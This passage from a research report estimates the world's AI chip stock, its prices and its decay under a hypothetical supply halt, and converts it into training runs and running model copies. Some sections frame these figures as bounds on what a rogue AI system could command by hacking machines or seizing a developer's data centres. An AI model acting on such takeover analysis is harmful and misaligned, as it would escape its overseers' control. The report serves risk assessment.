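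| End of 2025 | Chinese government speech, 1,590 exaflops | Chips in China, if measured at 16 bits | 1.6 million |
| About the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | Chips in China | 1.8 million |
| About the end of 2025 | ChinaTalk | The same, plus rented chips abroad | 2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million) |

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives the conference and IDC figures, and a reader cited the speech in a reply to ChinaTalk. The official counts may be lower because they leave out smuggled chips, though the figures don't confirm this.

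ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million chips inside China matches the sum of the New York Times figure for China's other chips and Epoch AI's median for smuggled ones. The match is partly a coincidence, because ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips and more domestic ones. The two figures also draw on some of the same sales data, so they aren't fully independent. A second ChinaTalk article started from how much computing power Chinese models would need and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk expects its total to be right only to within a factor of ten.

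The trend in China's computing power is clearer than its level. After four years of controls, China had more computing power than ever, but IDC's forecast of 2,782 exaflops by 2028 implies growth of only about 39% a year. At that rate, the worldwide stock would take more than two years to double, compared with about eight months in 2025.

### Russia

There is little public evidence about Russia's AI hardware. Nobody appears to publish regular estimates of its stock of accelerators, and companies have good reason to hide purchases that break sanctions.

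The American ban on exporting advanced chips to Russia was announced and took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in early March. The US government had threatened such controls for weeks, but there is no sign that Russian companies stockpiled many accelerators. Yandex, the country's largest internet company, had installed about 3,800 A100s in three supercomputers in 2021, equivalent to about 1,200 H100e. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, owned several hundred more A100s. Both companies launched large language models in 2023, so they evidently still had working machines more than a year after the cut-off.

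Russia had no equivalent of Huawei's Ascend. TSMC had manufactured its best-known homegrown processors, Baikal and Elbrus, but stopped. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that trade records showed an Indian drug company sending 1,111 Dell AI servers, worth $300 million, to Russia between April and August. That model holds eight accelerators. If every server was filled with H100s, this route alone brought in about 8,900 H100e, roughly seven times the computing power of Yandex's three supercomputers. The trade records don't show which chips were in the servers or where the servers went next.

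### How a worldwide halt would differ

In each of these cases, buyers who had warning stockpiled chips, and their existing machines kept running after the ban. Growth then slowed, and leaks and substitutes made up part of the loss. A worldwide halt would probably begin in the same way, but leaks would matter less. China could smuggle and rent accelerators because factories in Taiwan were still making millions of them for everyone else. If production stopped everywhere, a smuggler could only move an existing chip from one owner to another. That would help the new owner but add nothing to the world's total, so growth would stop more completely than it did in China.

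A worldwide halt would also leave less room for stockpiling. Huawei could stockpile because it was one customer among many, and TSMC could give it a larger share of the output. All customers together can't take more than the factories make. If governments announced a worldwide halt in late 2026 and allowed 120 more days of deliveries, as they did for Huawei, buyers would receive about 15 million more H100e at the current pace of sales, most of which they would have received anyway. Nvidia could put aside extra dies or memory for later, but only by shipping fewer finished chips in the meantime.

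China's own chips would matter if the halt did not cover its factories. By Somala and Bye's ratio, Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, which at the pace of late 2026 is roughly a million H100e a year. If 6% of the 42 million H100e sold by September failed each year, the world would lose about 2.5 million a year. Huawei's output would replace less than half of that, and might fall once the stored memory ran out.

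The American controls were meant to hold back Chinese companies and the Russian state, not an AI system, so they provide little evidence of how a system outside its developers' control would respond. Such a system might not be able to sign rental contracts or charter cargo planes, but it might be able to break into other people's computers.

The effect on AI progress is also hard to judge from China's experience. Researchers at DeepSeek estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones, Parekh reports. That is a short delay for a country with perhaps an eighth of the world's computing power. But Chinese developers had been training their models partly on the output of American ones, and the same researchers thought the gap could grow to nine months if they could no longer do so. In a worldwide halt, developers would have no better-supplied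 rival whose models they could train on.

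## What used-chip and rental prices show about old accelerators

Owners also retire chips that still work, usually when the chips earn less than they cost to run. A supply halt would change that calculation. Rental and resale prices show how close owners are to that point. In October 2026 they were far from it, since an A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, probably earned about three times what it cost to run.

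### When an old chip is worth running

The owner of an old chip has already paid for it, so the purchase price doesn't affect whether to keep it on. What counts is the money it brings in from now on:

*hourly profit = rent × share of hours rented − electricity − upkeep*

A better chip can push down the rent of an old one, but the old one stays profitable to operate until its rent falls below its running costs. The example below uses rents that the cloud company Massed Compute listed on 8 October 2026, as reported in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The other inputs are assumptions. Customers rent each chip 70% of the time, electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, and upkeep covers space, staff and repairs. An A100 draws about 800 watts and an H100 about 1,450, including each chip's share of the server and cooling.

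| Per hour | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed rent | $1.38 | $2.73 |
| Income at 70% rented | $0.97 | $1.91 |
| Electricity | $0.08 | $0.15 |
| Upkeep | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| Profit | $0.64 | $1.37 |
| Profit per year | $5,600 | $12,000 |

Rents would have to fall by about two thirds before an owner did better by switching off an A100 than by renting it out, and by slightly more for an H100. The price of electricity makes little difference, since even at 50 cents a kilowatt-hour the A100 would still make about 30 cents an hour.

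The calculation is different in a data centre with no spare power, because each old chip uses electricity that a newer one could use. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 critique of the industry's accounting, argues that this will make H100s uneconomic "at any rental price", citing a figure that Blackwell chips are roughly 25 times more efficient. But renters have been paying only about twice as much for a B200, which is a Blackwell chip, as for an H100. On 7 September 2026 the trading platform Ornn put the hourly rent at $6.75 for a B200 and $3.28 for an H100, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. If a B200 uses about 2 kilowatts in total, it earned $3.40 per kilowatt, compared with $2.26 for the H100. An owner short of power could therefore raise its income by half by replacing H100s with B200s, which is a reason to retire H100s that still work.

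### Rents since 2024

H100 rents fell steeply from early 2024 to the autumn of 2025 and then recovered a small part of the loss. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) puts the peak near $8 an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which surveys more than 100 companies that rent out or use GPUs, found that the hourly price of a one-year contract rose nearly 40%, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026.

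Most people in the business had expected H100 rental prices to fall, since Blackwell chips were arriving in large numbers and computed more cheaply. But demand from coding agents and open models grew faster than supply. Memory had also become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies put off installing new machines. SemiAnalysis reports that by March it was almost impossible to find H100s to rent on a contract of any length.

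| Date | A100 | H100 | B200 | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | | about $8.00 | | On-demand peak |
| October 2025 | | $1.70 | | One-year contract |
| 17 December 2025 | $1.35 | $2.10 | | Silicon Data index |
| March 2026 | | $2.35 | | One-year contract |
| 7 September 2026 | | $3.28 | $6.75 | Ornn index |
| 8 October 2026 | $1.35–1.38 | $2.73 | | One provider's list |
| 16 October 2026 | | $2.74 | | Completed rentals |

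These prices come from different sources and don't form a single series. The October price for completed rentals, $2.74 an hour, was 4.6% higher than a month before, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That implies about $2.62 in mid-September, nine days after Ornn's index had the H100 at $3.28. Either rents fell by a fifth in those nine days or the two indexes measure different things. The median advertised rent was higher still, at $3.53.

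Rents rose most for the newest chips in the second half of the year. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that the B200's spot rent rose 28% between May and November, clearly more than the H100's or A100's. The price of a two-year B200 contract rose only 14%, which suggests that renters expected the shortage to ease.

Chips older than the A100 have become cheaper, but customers still pay for them. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. The median price for models launched before 2020 fell from $1.77 an hour in October 2024 to $1.06 in November 2026. The median for models launched from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, rose from $1.35 to $1.60.

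By late November 2026, the rental price of an H100 had risen nearly 60% in a year, according to Sing Tao Daily (2026). Some analysts attribute the rise to tight credit, presumably because companies that can't borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones. If so, the rise is a poor measure of demand for AI, but it still shows that old chips gain value when new ones are hard to get.

However, one of the latest reports, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, describes a sudden surplus over the preceding weeks. Parekh writes that Anthropic has handed back rented chips and that SpaceX has cut its rents for Blackwells by nearly 30%. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers describe AI startups quietly trying to offload capacity they had committed to.

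One likely reason is that AI companies are earning less for what the chips produce. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that GPU rents rose during 2026 while the price of tokens, the small chunks of text that developers charge for, plunged. Usage surged, but spending growth slowed sharply. Developers can't keep paying higher rents for long while the prices they charge fall. Still, H100 rents would have to drop by more than a third to return to their level of a year ago, and even then they would comfortably cover power and upkeep.

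### What used chips sell for

Resale prices are harder to establish than rents. Barkr, which values GPUs for lenders, reported in April 2026 that used H100s were trading at $25,000 to $30,000 and A100s at $10,000 to $15,000. Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, written for a hardware reseller, gives only $15,000 to $20,000 for a retired H100. Barkr's H100 range is suspiciously high, since Epoch AI's average price for a new Hopper chip in late 2025 was about $25,600. Both companies also benefit if people believe that old chips hold their value.

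There is little data to check used-chip and rental prices against. Hashrate Index calls concrete prices the "most requested and least available information" in the used-GPU trade. Published figures mix asking prices with sale prices, and used cards with refurbished ones that have been tested and may carry a guarantee. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026) warns that its prices are not transaction data and can't support conclusions about the whole market. Even for rents, SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists contract survey data for only one chip, the H100.

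The trend in resale prices may be more reliable than their level, because Barkr's index compares each model with itself over time, so newer and better chips entering the market don't raise it. The index stood at 118 in March 2026, up from 100 in July 2024, after rising almost 8% in a single month. One-year rents had been climbing since October, and the resale index only began to recover after December, so the simpler reading is that buyers saw rents rise and then paid more for chips. Barkr instead presents the increase as evidence that resale prices no longer follow rents, which it describes as still far below their peak.

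A resale price also shows roughly how long the buyer expects a chip to last. At $12,500, an A100 that earns $5,600 a year after expenses takes a little over two years to pay for itself. Someone who bought one in 2026 to rent it out was therefore counting on it to keep earning until at least 2028, eight years after the model's launch. An H100 pays for itself in about a year and a half at Harrison's prices and in a little over two years at Barkr's.

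### Three years or six

A company that buys a chip spreads its cost over the years it expects to use the chip, an accounting practice called depreciation. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $10,000 a year on a three-year one, so the longer schedule makes early profits look better. Amazon, Microsoft and Google moved to six years and Meta to five and a half, according to Barkr. Amazon later went back to five years for some of its servers, which reduced its net income by $677 million over nine months.

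Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, thinks these depreciation schedules are far too long. He estimates that large technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and has called the practice a common kind of fraud, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025). Critics who favour a life of about three years mainly cite the pace of new releases. Nvidia brings out a better chip every year or so, and each one lowers the price of older chips.

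Princeton CITP argues that prices for used chips would collapse if their owners all tried to sell at once. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre products a year, while the universities, small cloud companies and other firms that might want used chips make up a much smaller market. Housing a used H100 also takes power and cooling, so the possible buyers are largely the same companies as the sellers.

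That is a good reason to doubt today's resale prices, which reflect a time when few large owners were selling. The same critique's evidence from rents has held up badly. It was written two months after rents reached their low in October 2025, and described rents of $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100 as barely above operating cost. Under the worked example's assumptions, those rents were about three times operating cost. H100 rents have since risen, and A100 rents have held steady even though the chips are a year older.

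Owners' experience supports longer estimates of useful life. Microsoft kept its cloud machines with V100s, the generation before the A100, in service for about seven and a half years, until September 2025. CoreWeave found new customers for H100s as soon as their first contracts ended. SemiAnalysis knows of H100 contracts that customers renewed at the rate agreed two or three years earlier, some running to 2028. An H100 bought for $30,000 in spring 2023 would have had a book value three years later of $15,000 on a six-year depreciation schedule, which matches the bottom of Harrison's range, and zero on a three-year schedule.

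So far, a useful life of five or six years looks more accurate than three. The V100 is an imperfect precedent, because Nvidia released new generations more slowly then and sold far fewer chips. The hardest test of this estimate will come around 2028 and 2029, when the very large purchases of 2025 and 2026 are three years old.

### Losing value without losing speed

The depreciation dispute is about money, and resolving it would tell us very little about how much computing the world's chips can do. An H100 was as fast when it rented for $1.70 an hour as when it rented for $8.

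Economists attribute depreciation to physical deterioration and to obsolescence, which is the loss of value that comes from better alternatives. AI models are an extreme case of obsolescence. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked the models sold through OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can easily switch between them. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, even though it answered questions as well as before. Chips do wear out, but most of the fall in their price also comes from obsolescence.

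Forecasting the stock from an accounting schedule would therefore be badly wrong. On a three-year schedule, the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026 would be worth nothing by late 2029. But if 6% failed each year and nobody switched off a working chip, about 35 million H100e would still be running. They might even do more useful work than today. Analysts at Alpine Macro, whom Ma cites, say that better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

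Obsolescence eventually puts chips out of use, but slowly. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips that AI researchers name in their papers. It projects about 15,300 mentions of the A100 in 2026, almost the same as the year before and well above the H100 and H200 combined. Mentions of the V100, from 2017, are down by a third, and the K80, from 2014, has nearly disappeared. Academics can't always afford the latest hardware, so these counts are a better guide to how long chips remain usable than to what leading developers choose.

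### Who buys and sells used chips

Most second-hand accelerators come from large cloud companies. Specialist firms collect, test and resell them to smaller clouds, universities and businesses. Refurbishing pays well because certified H100s keep 15 to 25 percentage points more of their value than untested ones, according to Hashrate Index. Barkr finds that complete eight-GPU servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, since anyone buying a single card also needs a machine to put it in. Some of the "used" Blackwells on sale in early 2026 came from cancelled orders and had never been run.

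Nobody publishes the total volume of used-GPU sales. Compute Exchange, which opened a marketplace for used GPUs in July 2026, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that buyers had asked for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs. Those requests may not have led to sales, and even 50,000 H100s would be about 0.1% of the chips sold so far.

The secondhand trade moves chips between owners and adds nothing to the stock. If a cloud company sells 10,000 A100s to a university, those chips count as about 3,200 H100e both before and after the sale. Adding secondhand sales to new ones would count them twice. A resale raises the amount of computing in use only if the seller had left the chips switched off.

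Old cryptocurrency-mining cards are a partial exception. Many miners used gaming GPUs until 2022, when Ethereum, the main currency they mined with them, stopped needing them. Estimates of the AI stock leave out gaming GPUs, so a mining card that starts running AI models adds capacity those estimates don't count. Some networks already link spare GPUs in homes, offices and mining sites over the internet. Yardeni Research, which Ma also cites, could not find out how many. Such networks are slower than a data centre and suit small models best. Bitcoin-mining machines are no use for AI because their chips can do only one kind of calculation.

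### What owners would do in a halt

In the shortage of early 2026, rents rose by nearly 40% in five months even though chip makers were delivering more computing power than ever. A halt would stop deliveries altogether, so rents would probably rise much further. SemiAnalysis argues that customers could pay much higher rents because AI tools return five to ten times what they cost. The recent slowdown in spending makes that doubtful as a general rule, and SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals itself. A war or a frightening AI incident might reduce demand while also cutting supply. But owners would have no reason to switch off A100s unless rents fell by two thirds, and no new chips would be arriving to compete with them.

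Higher rents would make almost any repair worthwhile. Workshops in China repair H100s for up to $2,800, which is less than the profit an H100 earns in three months at October's rents. Owners would also drop their plans to replace working chips. This would make little difference in the first years, when most of the stock would be too young to retire. But from about 2031, chips bought in 2025 would stay in use until they broke, instead of being retired after the normal six years.

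Bringing retired machines back into use would add very little capacity. Makers had sold only about 0.3 million H100e by the end of 2022, less than 1% of the total sold by September 2026. Even if owners had retired all of those chips and could revive them, total capacity would barely rise. Filling idle hours on working chips would add far more. An owner who raises the share of hours rented from 70% to 90% gets 29% more work from the same chips.

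Some owners would hold on to spare capacity instead. In the spring of 2026, some customers with on-demand GPUs refused to give them up for fear of not getting them back, although others divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Governments might also reserve chips for hospitals or the military. Where owners were free to sell, universities and small firms would lose their chips to the richest AI developers. An AI system that had to rent its hardware would pay more for each extra chip, while one that broke into other people's machines would pay nothing and would find more of them switched on.

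## How much computing a fixed stock could do: a worked calculation

If deliveries of new chips had stopped at the end of September 2026, about 35 million H100e would probably still be running three years later. That stock could run hundreds of millions of copies of a large AI model at once, on favourable assumptions, or train models with far more computation than any developer is known to have used. Some inputs to this calculation are much less certain than others.

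### Growth against decay

After a halt, the stock shrinks like this:

*stock after t years = (R + P) × e^(−δt)*

R is the computing power running on the day of the halt, in H100e. P is the pipeline, the chips that owners can still install after the halt. The constant e is about 2.718, and t is the time in years. The retirement rate, δ (delta), is the rate at which the remaining chips fail at any moment. It almost equals the share lost each year when losses are small, but is somewhat higher when they are larger. For example, δ is about 0.06 for a 6% annual loss and 0.22 for a 20% annual loss.

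Without a halt, the stock would have followed a different formula:

*stock after t years = S × gᵗ*

S is the stock at the start and g is the factor by which it grows each year, recently about 2.5.

By the end of 2025, 20 million H100e had been sold. If supply then halted, 18.3 million would remain after three years at a failure rate δ of 0.03, 15.3 million at 0.09 and 8.1 million at 0.30. If the stock had instead kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have reached about 310 million. Even at the highest of these failure rates, the world would lose 12 million H100e to failures, far fewer than the 290 million that the halt would prevent from being added.

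By September 2026 the sold stock was about 42 million H100e, of which about 33 million were running and 9 million were not yet installed. The table starts from the 42 million total and uses the low, middle and high retirement rates that best fit the failure records.

| Lost each year | δ | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 40 million | 38 million | 34 million |
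| 6% | 0.06 | 35 million | 31 million | 23 million |
| 20% | 0.22 | 22 million | 14 million | 5 million |

These figures assume a halt at the border. If the halt were at the fab instead, the dies already made would raise every figure in the table by 26 to 33%.

The starting total could be wrong by a similar amount. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that more than 60 large sites accounted for about 12 million H100e in July 2026, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power. Dividing 12 million by 27% gives a world total of about 44 million H100e, compared with about 36 million from extrapolated sales for the same month. But the 12 million includes sites still under construction, so the 44 million is probably too high.

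The formula also adds the whole pipeline on the first day, though installation would take months, and keeps δ constant, so it would miss a late defect like Titan's. The three-year column is therefore more reliable than the ten-year one.

The least certain number is the stock the world would have had without a halt. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would take 42 million H100e to about 660 million by September 2029. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts growth since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate the stock would reach 1.5 billion. But Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected chip production to slow after 2027 as accelerators used up more of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. That slowdown, together with Dean's assumption about better chip designs, implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year, or some 200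 million H100e by 2029.

Cost also makes 660 million look high. Buyers would have to add about 390 million H100e in the third year. Dean projected a full cost of $15,000 per H100e in 2027, including the data centre. Even at half that price, the third year's chips would cost about $3 trillion, while Epoch AI expected the industry's spending to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026. But if growth slowed to 1.7-fold, a halt would still leave the world in 2029 with only about a sixth of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

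### An earlier or later halt

Because the stock has grown so much faster than it decays, the date of a halt matters more than the failure rate. If the stock multiplied by g in the year before the halt, failures take this long to undo that year's growth:

*years = ln g ÷ δ*

The stock tripled in 2025, so failures at an annual rate δ would take ln 3/δ, or about 1.1/δ, years to undo that growth. That is about 18 years at the middle estimate of δ = 0.06, 12 years at 0.09 and 3.7 years at 0.30. No one has run an accelerator for 18 years, though, and wear might well shorten the time.

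The next table shows how much each year of delay adds. The last row assumes that growth continues at 2.5-fold.

| Deliveries stop | Sold stock | Left after 3 years, losing 6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 1.6 million | 1.3 million |
| End of 2024 | 6.9 million | 5.7 million |
| End of 2025 | 20 million | 17 million |
| September 2026 | 42 million | 35 million |
| September 2027 | 105 million | 87 million |

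A halt at the end of 2024 would have left about a third as much computing power as one at the end of 2025. At the current rate, each month of deliveries adds about 8% to the stock, and chip failures, at 6% a year, would take 15 months to remove that much. If governments spent six months negotiating a halt while deliveries continued, the 42 million would grow to 66 million.

### Converting the stock into training runs

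The time that a training run takes depends on its size and on the chips available:

*time = total FLOP ÷ (H100e × operations per second × utilisation)*

One H100e can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak speed. Well-optimised training typically reaches 35 to 50% of that, and Dean assumes 40%. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. At 35% utilisation, those chips would perform 1.2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second and could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training run in about five days. At 20%, they would need eight and a half days.

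Grok 4's training run is the largest with a published estimate, but newer models have probably needed more computation. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has continued since Grok 4's release in July 2025, a leading run in late 2026 needs about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take 39 days on the same 1.7 million H100e.

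| Chips | H100e | Time to repeat Grok 4's run | Largest run in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 100,000 H100s | 0.1 million | 83 days | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.5 days | 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 4.9 days | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All running chips, September 2026 | 33 million | 6 hours | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The last row is a theoretical ceiling, because nobody could pool the whole world's chips for a single run. In training, groups of chips work on different pieces of data, and each group calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups must combine those changes before starting the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes for each change, every group has to send and receive about 2,000 gigabytes. Inside a data centre, thousands of short, fast cables carry that data. A link between two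 cities that carried a terabit a second would need 16 seconds to send it once. If the calculation took ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

Engineers can reduce the waiting by compressing the changes or exchanging them less often, and a company can lay more fibre between its own campuses. A few large sites can therefore work together, but thousands of sites with different owners and ordinary internet connections would be far harder to combine.

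The chips also differ so much in speed that the fast ones would sit idle while the slow ones finished, unless engineers divided the work very carefully. Google's, Amazon's and Huawei's chips also need different software from Nvidia's. If GPUs and their memory failed as often as they did during Llama 3's training, breakdowns would interrupt work on 20 million chips every 17 seconds.

The largest single site is a more realistic guide to the largest run. According to Epoch AI, the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 100,000 H100e or less, and had reached 470,000 by December 2025. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the current largest site, Colossus 2, has 1.5 million H100e, about 4% of the running stock.

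If training runs kept growing fivefold a year from 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, after about six months they would need all the computing Colossus 2 could do in 100 days. A developer could then make a run nearly four times larger by using the same chips for a year. It could also move chips from its other sites to its largest one. Meta plans to have 3.7 million H100e at its Hyperion site by January 2028. It already owned about 2.3 million in total at the end of 2025, so even under a halt it could fill much of the site by emptying others. A halt would slow the growth of training runs fairly soon, but the largest site could keep growing for some time after the world's total stock had stopped growing.

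### Converting the stock into running copies

When a model produces a token, it performs about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, for each parameter that it uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token therefore needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The number of copies that a stock can run is:

*copies = H100e × operations per second × utilisation ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second)*

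A copy here means one stream of output, such as one agent working on one task. Many copies can share one set of the model's files. Suppose each copy produces 50 tokens a second, or roughly 37 words, and the chips reach 10% utilisation. The 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could then support 320 million copies, and the 33 million running in September 2026 could support 660 million.

All of these inputs are uncertain, and the result is proportional to each. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, starting from 16 million H100e.

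| Change | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 320 million |
| Model uses 20 billion parameters per token | 1.6 billion |
| Model uses a trillion parameters per token | 32 million |
| Utilisation of 30% | 960 million |
| Utilisation of 1% | 32 million |
| 10 tokens a second per copy | 1.6 billion |
| 500 tokens a second per copy | 32 million |

Several unfavourable assumptions together have a much larger effect. If a model used a trillion parameters per token and the chips ran at 1% utilisation, the stock could run only 3.2 million copies.

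Epoch AI made a more detailed calculation with Kimi K2.6. It found that the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by late 2025, about 40% of the world's computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens of output a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is 10 million to 400 million copies. The simple formula gives about 170 million copies for the same chips, which is within that range.

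Two other estimates are harder to compare because they assume different kinds of copy. Dean forecast that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking at 500 words a second. That 6% is around a million H100e by Dean's projections, or one per copy. The simple formula gives a similar figure of about 1.5 million copies at that speed, although Dean also assumed specialised inference chips and much better algorithms. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon run on cheap models. The formula also gives that number if each agent uses a small enough model.

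The number of copies is a poor measure of how much work they could do. Kimi K2.6 scores 152 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is close to the level GPT-5 reached in August 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI thinks that even GPT-5.5, from April 2026, was significantly larger than Kimi K2.6, so the same chips would probably run fewer copies of the best current models.

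### Why peak speed misleads for inference

Epoch AI's range spans a factor of 40 mainly because the length of the text each copy has to read varies. A model first reads all the input at once and stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with the cache for each conversation in progress.

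Moving data often takes much longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI calculated timings for a rack of 72 GB200s running Kimi K2.6, whose parameters take up 500 gigabytes when stored at half a byte each. If 100 users each sent 8,000 tokens of input and wanted 1,000 tokens of output, moving data during the output stage would take about 920 milliseconds, while the arithmetic would take about 30 milliseconds. The chips' arithmetic units would be idle for about 97% of that stage, so making them twice as fast would save almost no time.

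Serving more users at once reduces the waste, because the chips can fetch the parameters once for everybody. Operators can also use the idle arithmetic capacity to read the next users' input. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 users at once. With 25,000 tokens, it stops rising at about 130 users, because reading the longer inputs uses up the spare capacity much sooner.

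Memory also limits how many conversations a server can handle at once, however fast its chips are. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 of them, which leaves 140 for the conversations' cache. By Epoch AI's figures, a conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 0.28 gigabytes of cache, and one of 128,000 tokens needs about 4.5. The server has room for about 500 of the short conversations or 31 of the long ones.

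Long inputs are normal for AI agents. In SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, which uses recorded coding sessions, the median request has 142,016 tokens of input and only 444 of output. That suggests the lower end of Epoch AI's range is more relevant to agents than the upper end. But Epoch AI treated every request as new, while an agent that repeatedly sends the same growing file of notes can reuse most of its cache, so the figure for agents is probably some way above the minimum of 10 million copies.

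The upper end depends more on theory than on measurement. Epoch AI's calculation initially overestimated the results of 111 test runs fivefold on average. The error was smaller in the tests with the highest output, but even those used far fewer chips than a full rack. Epoch AI then adjusted the calculation to match the tests, which implied that the chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. This cut the estimated output of a GB200 rack with short inputs from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

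Agentic inference capacity, as measured by Li, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew only 2.6-fold, partly because newer chips have improved faster in memory and in the links between chips than in peak arithmetic speed. If both figures describe the whole stock, buyers added 1.6 H100e for every H100e at the start of the year, and 3.6 units of inference capacity for every unit at the start. Each added H100e therefore provided 3.6 ÷ 1.6, or about 2.3, times as much agentic inference as an H100e of the older chips.

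This makes the date of a halt even more important for inference. A halt one year earlier would have left 38% as much peak computing power (1 ÷ 2.6) but only 22% as much capacity to run agents (1 ÷ 4.6). Inference capacity would also probably fall more slowly than the H100e count after a halt, because the oldest chips are likely to fail first and contribute the least.

Epoch AI earlier calculated that inference capacity was growing more slowly, at 3.4-fold a year, or about as fast as computing power. That calculation covered chips sold up to late 2025 and held the model and its input length fixed, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis measures the number of agents more directly. Its benchmark replays real coding sessions on a system and counts how many agents the system can serve at once per megawatt, at speeds users would accept. Benchmark results for all the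 main chips would be a better basis for counting copies than peak speed.

### What 1%, 10% and 50% of the stock would support

The shares below are bounds on how much of the stock a single AI system might command. They apply to the 42 million H100e sold by September 2026, once owners have installed them all. The lower number of copies comes from Epoch AI's estimate for long inputs, and the higher from the simple formula. The lower number is calculated as if the whole stock performed like Blackwell chips, so a system with mostly older chips would run fewer copies.

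| Share | H100e | Copies at 50 tokens a second | Time to repeat Grok 4's run, if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 420,000 | 0.5–8 million | 20 days |
| 10% | 4.2 million | 5–84 million | 2 days |
| 50% | 21 million | 24–420 million | 9 hours |

One per cent of the stock is about as much computing power as OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2024. An AI system that rented or stole this much could spread it across many sites, because each copy can run on a single server or a few neighbouring ones. Training a successor, however, would require most of those chips to be in one place or a few well-connected ones. Even the lower figure of half a million copies, working day and night, would be a very large workforce if each were as capable as a skilled person.

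Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, a leading developer, used 10 to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025. A system that gained control of such a company's data centres could use that share without taking chips from anyone else.

That share may also rise. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's computing power between them. If theirs quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they would have about 80% within five years. Dean expected the largest two or three companies to each have 15 to 20%, or 15 to 20 million H100e, by the end of 2027. A later halt could therefore leave one company's systems with a larger share of a larger stock.

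Half the stock would be much harder to take, because even Google, the largest owner, held only about a quarter at the end of 2025. The system would have to control the data centres of several large companies and displace most of their customers, who would notice quickly. Demand is already straining supply, and Epoch AI found that the number of tokens AI companies process was growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them. A system might still reach 50% if companies and governments willingly gave it the work.

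Going from 10% to 50% of the stock would let the system run five times as many copies and experiments, but not necessarily a training run five times as large. Colossus 2, the largest site, has less than 4% of the 42 million H100e, so a system with 10% would already have more chips than that site can hold. To use the rest in the same run, the system would have to link distant sites or persuade people to move the chips.

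## Whether AI could keep improving without new chips

Software progress means getting more capability from the same computing power through better algorithms and methods. It would continue after a supply halt, since researchers would still have tens of millions of H100e. Recent measurements suggest that better software makes a given chip about twice as productive each year, or somewhat more. But researchers made those gains while their computing power was also growing fast, and they disagree about whether the gains would slow down on fixed hardware or speed up as AI systems took over the research.

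### How researchers measure software progress

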